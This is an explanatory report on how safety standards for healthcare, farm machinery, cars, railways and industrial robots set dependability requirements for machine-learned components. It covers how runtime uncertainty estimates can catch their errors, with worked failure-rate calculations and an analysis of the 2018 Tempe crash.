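# Dependability of learned software in healthcare, agriculture, transport and manufacturing, and the role of runtime uncertainty handling

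## Dependability, integrity levels and learned software

Learned software is software whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. Hospitals use it to interpret scans, farmers to steer tractors, carmakers to recognise pedestrians and road signs, and factories to watch for people near robots. In each case the learned component, the part produced by training, belongs to a larger machine or procedure that can hurt someone if the component is wrong. Its developers can measure how often it errs on test data, but they cannot list the situations in which it will err. One response is runtime uncertainty handling, in which additional software estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong while the system is running, and the system acts more cautiously when that likelihood is too high. Engineers and regulators have to judge whether this makes such systems dependable enough,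 and they use "dependable" in a fairly exact sense.

### Dependability, faults and failures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the usual definitions of dependability in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which grew out of discussions that began in 1980. A dependable system delivers service that its users can justifiably trust, so a system that has avoided failure only by luck does not qualify. Because every real system sometimes fails, they add a second definition that works as a test, by which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Applying this test requires someone to decide how frequent and how severe failures can acceptably be.

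Dependability has five attributes. For a driverless tractor, availability means that it is ready to work when the farmer needs it, and reliability means that it keeps working correctly through the day. Safety means that it causes no catastrophic harm to people or its surroundings. Integrity means that nothing has improperly altered its software or data, and maintainability means that its owner or maker can repair and modify it.

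Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the delivered service stops being correct. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, and a fault is what engineers judge to have caused it. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input activates it and produces an error. If the error spreads through later calculations and reaches the delivered service, the system fails. Many errors don't cause a failure because later data overwrite them or a redundant component catches them.

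Systems also contain other systems, so a component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it. When a camera program overlooks a cyclist, the program has failed. For the car, that failure is a fault that can cause an error in the planned path and, if nothing intervenes, a collision. Designers of runtime uncertainty handling accept that the component will sometimes fail and try to prevent its failure from making the car fail, a strategy that Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance.

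### A machine that stops whenever in doubt

Safety is easy to achieve if other properties are ignored. A robot arm might have a camera that checks once a second for people within reach, and a controller that halts the arm whenever a check is doubtful. An eight-hour shift contains 28,800 checks. If one in a thousand is doubtful, the arm halts about 29 times, and if a worker needs two minutes to restart it each time, it is idle for nearly an hour of the shift. The arm may never hurt anyone, but its availability is poor, and the workers have a reason to switch the camera off.

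Avižienis and colleagues say that safety and availability conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other. Factories have mostly favoured safety. *Dependable AI*, an overview from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes the light barriers and cages that deactivate a machine completely when a person enters its zone. This prevents people and robots from working closely together.

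Halting is not always safe, so the 2004 taxonomy distinguishes fail-halt systems, whose failures all consist of stopping, from fail-safe systems, whose failures all have minor consequences. A fail-halt robot arm is usually also fail-safe, but a fail-halt car often is not, because stopping suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

### Integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that comes from active electrical, electronic or programmable systems, such as a sensor and a controller that shut a valve when pressure rises. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), distinguishes it from passive protection such as firewalls and physical separation. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Voting on the first part of the third edition ended on 13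 November 2026, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 begin with a risk analysis, which tells them what protective functions a machine needs and how much risk each must remove. They then give each function a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The level belongs to a function, such as "stop the arm when a person is within reach", and not to the camera or the computer. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, the level sets a limit on the probability of failure each time. For functions that act more often or run continuously, which includes most of what learned components do, it sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour:

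| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent average time between dangerous failures, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These failure rates are too low to measure by watching one machine, so engineers calculate them from failure data on the parts. The calculation works best for hardware, which wears out at rates they can record. A software mistake is present from the start and does harm whenever a particular input triggers it. As Lundteigen explains, a SIL therefore sets not only a failure rate but also how much effort goes into architecture, software, procedures and tools, because the calculated rates leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, for instance,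 the standard highly recommends static analysis, a systematic check of error-prone parts of the programming language, which it does not call for at SIL 1 or SIL 2. Cars, machinery and farm equipment have their own scales, built on similar ideas.

### Why learned components fit badly

Before learned software, safety engineers faced another unfamiliar technology, the programmable controller. In the 1980s many of them doubted that it could replace relays in protective systems. They argued that software was harder to inspect than wiring and that its faults could stay hidden until some unusual condition triggered them. Engineers eventually addressed these concerns by specifying exactly what the program must do, restricting the programming language, reviewing the code, and testing the result against the specification.

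That answer depends on a specification, and a learned component does not have a complete one. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of detecting a human being in a camera image. Developers use training data for this task because no one can write down how to do it. The examples take the place of a specification, and Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, concludes that the expected behaviour can be specified only in part. This undermines much existing practice. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that certification requires correct and complete specifications before operation, and that traditional safety engineering also relies on deterministic behaviour, well-defined surroundings and a human operator who can take over. Lundteigen reads the 2010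 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence.

Developers also repair learned software differently. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to some lines of code and correct them. A neural network's answer depends on a very large number of numerical weights acting together, so no single weight is at fault. Developers can retrain the network with more examples, but this also changes its behaviour on other inputs and may make some correct answers wrong. The difference is one of degree, because large conventional programs also contain what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, which appear only under rare combinations of conditions and are hard to reproduce. However, a programmer who finds such a fault can remove it.

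Correct behaviour on one input is also weak evidence of correct behaviour on another. Small changes to an image can alter a network's answer, and Rueß and Burton note that a network can even be wrong on inputs from its own training data, because training is an approximate search that may not fit every example.

Suppose, using invented but ordinary figures, that a detector processes ten images a second and is wrong on one in a thousand. It then produces 36 wrong outputs an hour, whereas SIL 1 in the table above allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, since many wrong outputs are harmless and the next image may correct them, but dangerous failures would have to be more than a million times rarer than wrong outputs to meet SIL 1.

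An average error rate also hides the variation that matters most. A detector that spends a tenth of its working hours in fog might have an error rate of 0.2% in clear weather and 8.2% in fog, which averages 1%. A designer who plans for 1% overestimates the error rate fivefold in clear weather and underestimates it about eightfold in fog. The case for estimating uncertainty at run time rests largely on this variation, because the system can find out whether it is foggy now, whereas the designer could not know this in advance.

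### Uncertainty as the probability of a stated error

In this field, uncertainty is the probability that an output has a stated kind of error. The kind has to be stated because errors differ in their consequences. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of vehicles driving in close convoy. A learned component estimates the grip of the road under the leading vehicle, which limits how hard that vehicle can brake, and the follower uses the estimate to set its distance. At 20 metres per second, a leader on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can stop in about 25 metres. If the component estimates 0.5, the follower's computer calculates that the leader needs 41 metres and keeps the follower about 15 metres too close. An estimate that is too high only makes the gap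 longer than necessary, so the uncertainty that matters for safety is the probability that the estimate is too low.

Groß and colleagues add that the figure should be a bound that the available data justify at a chosen level of confidence. If a component makes no errors on 1,000 independent test images, its developers can say with 95% confidence only that its error probability is below about 0.3%. On this reading, total uncertainty means not knowing whether the error is present, rather than knowing that it is.

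Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation in the data. For example, a shape at dusk may look equally like a post and a person, and more pictures of the same sort will not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which may arise because its training data included few wheelchair users, for instance. *JUCAL* (2026) states that epistemic uncertainty is usually expected to shrink as training data accumulate.

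*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that for many practical sources of uncertainty, this division depends on the chosen model, since a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. A thermal camera, for example, might tell the post from the person. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data of the same kind need not reduce lack of knowledge at all. The proof uses a toy world with two settings. All the training examples come from setting 0, where the labels are coin flips. In setting 1, a hidden bit fixes the label. Any number of examples from setting 0 reveals nothing about that bit, while one example from setting 1 reveals it completely. Similarly, if a tractor maker has filmed only summer fields, another million summer pictures would do little to reduce its uncertainty about snow, but a few days of filming in winter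 might reduce it a great deal.

Engineers who have to do something about uncertainty often prefer a classification by where it arises. Kläs presents one that he developed with A. M. Vollmer, with traffic-sign recognition as the running example:

- **Model fit** covers the errors that remain when the component works on good images of the kind it was built for. Developers estimate it from ordinary test results.
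- **Input quality**, which Kläs calls data quality, covers the additional errors that come from poor light, low resolution or a dirty lens. Knowing that an image is blurred does not help anyone read the sign, but it does show that the reading is less certain. Training tends to discard such information, which is a reason to model uncertainty separately, as the "uncertainty wrappers" from Kläs's institute do.
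- **Scope compliance** concerns use outside the conditions for which developers built and tested the component. A recogniser tested on German signs may meet American ones. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests checking the vehicle's GPS position against the intended area.

Scope affects the other two estimates, because the test results behind them support statistical conclusions only within it. Scope can also change while the vehicle stays in the same place. For example, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

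### The runtime loop

At run time, an estimator attaches an uncertainty estimate to every output of the learned component, such as a friction value. Both go to an uncertainty handler, which Groß and colleagues place between the part of the system that perceives and the part that decides. If the estimate is within the highest acceptable uncertainty, the output passes through unchanged; if not, the system uses a fallback. In the convoy, the fallback is to assume the best grip the leading vehicle could have, which gives the longest following distance. Other systems may slow down, stop or ask a person. Conventional error handling is the special case in which uncertainty is always either 0 or 1. Values in between allow a graded response, and they also make the threshold depend on cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents built on language models, bases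 the decision to step in on whether the expected value of doing so exceeds its cost, however large the uncertainty score. For the robot arm, that cost includes two minutes of lost production at every halt.

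## Setting the dependability requirement in each sector

An uncertainty handler needs a limit on acceptable uncertainty, which engineers derive from the harm the machine could do. They identify a hazard, such as a tractor running over a person, and rate how badly it would injure someone, how often people are in the way and whether they could escape. The combined ratings give an integrity level for the protective function. Engineers can then use that level and how often the function has to work to calculate how often the learned component may err. Standards give detailed instructions for every step except this last calculation, whose result can vary by a factor of more than a billion depending on its assumptions.

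### A person in front of a driverless tractor

ISO 25119 is the functional safety standard for control systems on tractors and other farm machines. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2010), the first edition of its second part, contains these rating scales:

| Rating | Severity of the injury | Exposure: how often, or share of operating time | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
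| 0 | First aid at most | Once in a lifetime, or under 0.01% | Easy |
| 1 | Needs medical attention, full recovery | Less than once a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% | More than 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Life-threatening, survival probable | More than once a year, or 0.1% to 1% | More than 90% of people avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or severe disability | More than once a month, or 1% to 10% | The average person generally cannot avoid harm |
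| 4 | (not used) | Almost every operation, or over 10% | (not used) |

A tractor can kill someone, so the severity rating is 3. Engineers rate exposure by both frequency and duration and use the higher rating. Suppose a tractor works 500 hours a year, and on 30 occasions someone spends two minutes in its danger zone. That adds up to one hour, or 0.2% of the operating time, so the duration rating is 2. But 30 occasions a year is more than one a month, so the frequency rating, and therefore the exposure rating, is 3.

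Avoidance depends on who the person is. A farm worker who hears the tractor can usually step aside, and on an ordinary tractor the driver can brake. KAN, the German commission that represents employers, employees, government and accident insurers in safety standardisation, points out in *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) that the public can generally walk into the danger zones of such machines. It wants detection to cover children and people with impaired abilities, and manufacturers to test with dummies that lie and kneel as well as stand. Nobody can count on a child lying in tall grass to move out of the way, which is a good reason to rate avoidance 3.

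The ratings combine into an agricultural performance level, from AgPL a, the least strict, to AgPL e. Ratings this high put the function at the strict end of the scale. The current edition, ISO (2019), does not set a level for any particular application. A standard for one type of machine can set one, and otherwise the manufacturer decides. Manufacturers with different assumptions about how often people cross a field could therefore arrive at different levels for the same function.

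Some developers have looked outside agriculture for a method. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and travels at up to 3 metres per second. Its developers found that the safety systems of autonomous industrial vehicles could not handle the variability of an orchard, and concluded that they should do their own risk assessment under ISO 13849-1, the general standard for machine controls.

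Like a SIL, a performance level applies to a whole protective function. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the second part of ISO 18497, deals more closely with perception. It requires designers to prevent the system from missing a person, detecting them too late, mistaking them for something else, or placing them in the wrong position. These are different errors, so each would need its own uncertainty estimate. Late detection matters even at low speed. If the orchard robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from full speed in about 2.3 metres, but detecting a person one second late adds 3 metres.

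The standard also lists typical causes. Crops and dust can hide a person, low sun can blind a camera, and on uneven ground a laser scanner may point at the soil or the sky. A thermal camera may not detect someone whose temperature matches the surroundings. The listed causes of misclassification include a model that interprets its surroundings inadequately because of its training or validation, which applies directly to learned components. ISO acknowledges that no sensor works perfectly in all conditions, and it covers detection performance only in a non-binding, informative annex. A manufacturer can therefore learn much from ISO 18497 about what to guard against, but has to work out a tolerable miss rate itself.

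Designers can reduce the risk by improving warnings as well as detection. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot, its perception system and the people nearby as three interacting state machines, each of which moves between a few defined conditions with given probabilities. The researchers used a program called PRISM to calculate how much risk different designs would remove, so they could compare a more expensive object detector with a more elaborate warning system. If warnings keep most people out of the way, the detector has fewer chances to fail. An overly strict requirement also reduces safety if it prevents anyone from building a driverless machine, because farmers would then still have to climb on and off manually operated ones. KAN reports that climbing on and off causes at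 least half of the accidents with those machines.

### A pedestrian in front of a car

Carmakers follow ISO 26262. The positioning-technology company u-blox explains that this standard uses the same three factors as ISO 25119, under the names severity, exposure and controllability, to assign an automotive safety integrity level from ASIL A to ASIL D. For example, a car can kill a pedestrian at city speed (severity), city drivers meet pedestrians constantly (exposure), and a pedestrian who has stepped into the road often cannot get back in time (controllability). The highest rating on all three factors gives ASIL D, and lowering any one by a step gives ASIL C.

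A pedestrian detector must be more dependable when no attentive driver is present. A driver who is watching the road can often brake when the detector misses a pedestrian, so the hazard is more controllable than in a driverless car, where nobody can brake. The same network, with the same error rate, might be acceptable as driver assistance but far from acceptable without a driver.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the system is a backup in case they are distracted. A missing alert therefore counts as a minor failure, and the alerting function is allowed to fail up to once per 1,000 flight hours.

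For road vehicles, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts the least strict automotive level at roughly one failure per million hours. The numerical targets in ISO 26262 cover random hardware failures, and *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that the standard does not address the particular characteristics of deep learning. A detector that misses a pedestrian while all its hardware works falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault.

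Software in cars also has to react quickly. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car has less than a second to detect the person and apply the brakes.

Railways deal with people on the track differently, because trains stop so slowly. A passenger train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about a kilometre to stop, which is often farther than a driver or a camera can see. Railways therefore use fences and level-crossing barriers to keep people off the line. Signals keep trains apart and protect a stopped train from the one behind, whereas nothing similar protects a car that stops on a motorway. For technical systems such as signalling, European Commission Implementing Regulation 2015/1136 sets a design target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour where a failure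 could lead directly to a catastrophic accident.

### A worker beside a robot

Machine builders can use either ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e, or IEC 62061, which applies the SIL scale to machinery. ISO 13849-1 sets the required level from three coarse ratings. The possible injury is slight or serious, exposure is rare or frequent, and avoidance is possible or scarcely possible. A worker who often reaches into the range of an industrial arm is frequently exposed to serious injury. If the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to dodge it, the function that stops the arm needs PL d. Otherwise, it needs PL e. PL d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2.

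For industrial robots, engineers can start from the levels already set in the standard ISO 10218. Its 2011 editions required PL d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the February 2025 editions give each function its own default. The protective stop, which halts the arm when a sensor detects a person, defaults to PL d or SIL 2. The emergency stop defaults to only PL c or SIL 1. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

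The 2025 editions also usually require only PL b for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. Other robots may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay within ISO 10218's limits for contact with the body. Such a robot may not need a person detector, so a designer who has trouble proving that a learned detector is reliable enough could instead choose a weaker or slower arm.

The general standards have a gap for sensors, because a camera with no faults can still miss someone in dust or glare. A 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1, which iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* reproduces in part, is meant to fill it. The draft covers sensors that protect people in factories and may also apply in agriculture and public transport. It includes a minimum probability that the sensor's decision is right and treats "confidence information" as part of the sensor's safety-related output, so a sensor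 built to the draft could supply something close to an uncertainty estimate.

### A patient getting worse on a ward

Deterioration alarm software reads a patient's pulse, breathing and other measurements and warns nurses when the patient seems to be getting dangerously worse. The main hazard is a missing or late warning. Manufacturers manage this hazard under ISO 14971, which treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The training company Medical Device HQ notes that a rare but severe harm can therefore carry the same risk as a frequent mild one. Manufacturers decide which combinations to accept, usually by drawing up a matrix. ISO 14971 does not set a required failure rate.

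IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, sorts software into three classes. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, summarises them as class A if no injury is possible, B if a non-serious injury is possible, and C if death or serious injury is possible. An alarm that nurses rely on would normally belong in class C unless measures outside the software reduce the risk. The class determines how much of the development work the manufacturer has to document. Only class C requires a detailed design, for example. A detailed design is less useful for a neural network than for an ordinary program, because a description of the network's layers does not show which patients the network will miss.

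When manufacturers choose a class, they have to assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, complains that some auditors still apply this assumption to the whole risk analysis. The 2006 edition could be read that way, but a 2015 amendment limited the assumption to the choice of class. A more serious argument against putting a number on software failures appears in guidance on ISO 14971 published by BSI, the British standards body. According to the guidance, the probability of a software fault is very hard to estimate, so manufacturers should usually judge such risks by severity alone.

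Johner argues that an estimate of the right order of magnitude is enough, since each probability class in a typical risk matrix spans about two orders of magnitude. The case for estimating is even stronger for learned software, because a learned alarm makes errors often enough for its manufacturer to count them, whereas a programming mistake that appears once in ten years is hard to find in a test.

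Johner recommends starting from the harm and working backwards along the chain of causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manufacturer will accept one death from a missed warning per 100,000 hospital stays. One patient in 20 deteriorates. When the alarm stays silent, nurses on their ordinary rounds still notice nine in ten of these patients in time, and one in ten of the rest dies. If the alarm misses a fraction p of deteriorating patients, the number of deaths per stay is

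1/20 × p × 1/10 × 1/10 = p/2,000,

so p can be as high as 2%. This looks lenient compared with the figures for cars and robots, and the reason is that nurses catch most of the misses. Their contribution may shrink once the alarm is in use. If they come to rely on it and notice only half of the patients it misses, p must be no higher than 0.4%.

NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three current classes with two levels of rigour, the stricter of which would cover what are now classes B and C. The committee received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and the Johner Institute thinks the new edition may not appear until 2029.

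### How the sectors differ

| Function | Who may come to harm | Safe state | Time available | Cost of a needless stop or alarm | Number in the standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alarm | The patient | None that the software can bring about | Minutes to hours | Nurses' time, and less attention to later alarms | None; the manufacturer sets its own criteria |
| Person detection on a tractor | Workers, passers-by, children | Standing still with the implement off | A few seconds | Lost work, and perhaps a trip to the field to restart | A level from AgPL a to e, but no binding miss rate |
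| Pedestrian detection in a car | Pedestrians, and occupants of this and other cars | Usually standing still, but not in a fast lane | About a second | A possible rear-end collision | 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware at ASIL D; none for missed pedestrians |
| Train protection | Passengers, people on the track | Usually standing still behind signals | About 45 seconds to stop from 160 km/h | Delays along the line | 10⁻⁹ per hour for failures that could lead directly to catastrophe |
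| Person detection near a robot | The worker | Standing still, provided the arm traps nobody | A fraction of a second | Lost production | PL d by default, which is below 10⁻⁶ per hour |

The robot and the tractor are the easiest cases for runtime uncertainty handling, because both can stop when the software is uncertain, and the main consequence is lost work. The alarm is harder in one respect, because it has no output that is always safe. If the software stays silent when it is uncertain, a patient may go untreated, but if it sounds the alarm every time, nurses will soon stop responding. On a ward with 30 patients, software that assesses each patient once an hour makes 720 assessments a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% sends nurses to a bedside unnecessarily about seven times a day. However, the hospital usually has time to ask a person for a second opinion, which is not possible in a moving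 car.

### From hours to outputs and encounters

An hourly limit says little about a learned component until someone converts it into an error rate that developers can measure. Take a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of PL d, and suppose that it applies to the person detector on a driverless tractor. The detector produces ten outputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous, the tolerable error rate would be

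10⁻⁶ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per output,

or one error in 36 billion outputs. No one could hope to show that a neural network is this reliable.

Most of the time, though, there is nobody in front of the tractor, and the detector cannot overlook a person who is not there. If the tractor meets someone once in ten hours, it meets 100,000 people in a million hours. The limit allows one dangerous failure in that time, so the tolerable rate is

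10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

This is 360,000 times more lenient than the first figure, although the tractor and the accepted risk are the same. Dividing by encounters makes sense because a wrong output lasts a tenth of a second and harms no one unless a person is in front of the tractor at that moment. A broken relay is still broken when someone next walks in front of the tractor, so every such failure can lead to an accident.

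Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose essentially this calculation. They take it from the 2019 predecessor of the IEC 62998-1 draft. If L is the hourly limit and D is the number of times per hour that the function has to act, the probability P of an acceptable output must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D.

The minimum given for SIL 3 is 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With L at the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷, this corresponds to four demands an hour. That minimum might suit a robot that workers approach several times an hour, but it would be far too strict for a tractor in a remote field.

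Researchers disagree about whether such numbers should apply to software. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current functional safety standards rule out safety requirements with an explicit probability of failure. Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and prescribe careful development instead. Another objection is that a trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. Pai replies that the images arrive with some distribution, so the long-run share that the network gets wrong is a valid probability. This seems right, but the probability then depends on both the network and its surroundings. If the tractor moves to a field beside a footpath and meets ten people an hour, the tolerable rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per encounter without any change to the software. The stated conditions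 of use should therefore include the expected number of encounters. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) reports that manufacturers of farm machinery have begun to define these conditions as an "Agri-ODD".

An encounter also contains many images, and the detector does not have to be right on all of them. Pai works this out for the no-entry signs. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. During each approach the camera supplies twelve images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the probability of a miss on one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

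Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. With m = 0.1 the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably below the limit, and it reaches the limit at m = 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than one image in ten. An earlier analysis of the same system by other researchers used a different probability distribution and a threshold of five detections, and arrived at 0.19.

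The same voting rule applied to the tractor, with its limit of 10⁻⁵ per encounter, gives a tolerable miss rate of about 7.8% per image. A single hourly limit has now produced these requirements:

| What developers count | Assumption | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Every wrong output is dangerous | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Encounters | One person every ten hours | 10⁻⁵ |
| Images during an encounter | Twelve images, six detections are enough, errors are independent | 0.078 |
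| Images during an encounter | All twelve images are right or wrong together | 10⁻⁵ |

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* mentions image classifiers with an error rate of about 0.01. Classifying photographs differs from detecting people in a field, but the figure gives a sense of scale. This error rate is 360 million times too high for the first row of the table and 1,000 times too high for the second, but easily low enough for the third. The paper also argues that a classifier that fails once in 100 million images is still unusable in a car that may fail only once in a billion images, which is correct only if every misclassified image makes the car fail.

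The 7.8% figure is too optimistic because successive images are not independent. If low sun hides a person in one image, it will probably hide them in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a person in all twelve images or in none, so a miss rate of 7.8% per image means that it overlooks 7.8% of people, which is 7,800 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, but he uses it only to set the requirement and insists that testers check the result on realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable, provided that they measure misses per encounter as well as per image, because the per-image rate does not show whether errors come in runs.

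Voting also takes time. At ten images a second, collecting twelve takes 1.2 seconds, in which a machine moving at 3 metres per second travels 3.6 metres. A lower threshold would confirm a person sooner but cause more needless stops. Pai leaves false detections for later work and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic.

Cars gain less from this kind of conversion, because they are near other people so much of the time. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) divides driving into three speed ranges and estimates how often the traffic situation is potentially dangerous in each. The average, weighted by the time spent in each range, is 19.9%. Perception can therefore be allowed to miss objects about five times as often as the vehicle is allowed to fail. With a vehicle limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, this allows 5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per hour, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per output at ten outputs a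 second. To justify a more attainable figure, carmakers would have to show that most single misses are harmless even in a dangerous situation, for example because the next image corrects them.

These conversions show what a runtime uncertainty handler would have to achieve. Under the limit of 10⁻⁵, the tractor may fail to react to at most one person in 100,000. Suppose the detector alone misses one person in 1,000. If the handler flags 99 out of 100 of these misses as too uncertain and stops the tractor in time, the tractor fails to react to one person in 100,000, which just meets the limit. The remaining failures occur when the detector misses a person and the uncertainty estimate is low.

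## Failures that runtime uncertainty handling can and cannot prevent

The uncertainty estimator uses the camera image or patient record, the component's output, and facts about the surroundings such as position and weather. It can detect an error only if these data differ from those that accompany correct outputs. A handler can therefore flag 99 of every 100 misses only if at least 99 of them differ in this way, and a warning helps only if it leaves the system time to act.

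If E is the stated error and Z is everything the estimator can observe, the best possible estimate is the conditional probability P(E | Z). Suppose a detector encounters 10,000 people in clear daylight, all with much the same Z, and misses one. The best estimate is 0.01% for each of them, including the missed person. Although perfectly calibrated, this estimate does not help protect that person, because a handler strict enough to stop the machine in that case would also stop it in the other 9,999.

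Failures of learned components can be sorted by how much Z reveals about them:

| Failure | Example | Can an estimate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | Fog, mud on the lens, a missing blood test | Usually, because software can measure contrast or find an empty field |
| Ambiguous input | A shape at dusk that could be a post or a person | Usually, because the two answers get similar scores or alternate between images |
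| Input outside the conditions of use | A tractor tested only in summer works in snow | Often, if a sensor or a comparison with earlier data picks up the difference |
| Confident error on familiar-looking input | Someone kneeling among sacks of the same colour | Rarely |
| Wrong labels or a wrong target in training | Annotators left people lying down unmarked | Not if the estimator relies on the same labels |
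| Error shared by the component and its monitor | The same low sun blinds the camera that both use | Only with information from elsewhere |
| Harm after a correct output | An alarm sounds for the right patient, but no nurse is free | No, because the output contains no error |

Preventing even a failure near the top of the table requires the right measurement. If mud covers the camera lens, a network may report "no person" with a high score, because nothing in a plain brown image resembles a person. A separate contrast check would show that the image is useless, but not whether anyone is standing in front of the camera.

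A system can fail more often than calculated when its model and its uncertainty estimator fail for the same reason. The tractor in the last section met its limit of one missed person in 100,000 because the detector missed one in 1,000 and the handler caught 99% of those misses. If a tenth of the misses have a cause, such as low sun, that also defeats the estimator, the handler catches none of these and 99% of the rest. It then overlooks 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of all misses, and the tractor fails to react to about one person in 9,200, eleven times the limit.

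### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

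| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
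| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, so when it could not identify an object, it made a definite prediction that the object would stay out of the way.

Several obvious checks would have found nothing wrong. The car reported no sensor or system fault, and it was on a mapped route, in weather that Uber permitted, and within the 45 mph limit for testing. However, the changing classification was a clear sign of ambiguity, and an estimator could have detected it by counting the changes.

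There was also a little time to act on it. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. The classification had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact and several more times by 2.7 seconds. A handler would have had between about half a second and two seconds to spare, depending on how many changes it waited for. The NTSB estimates that an attentive human driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

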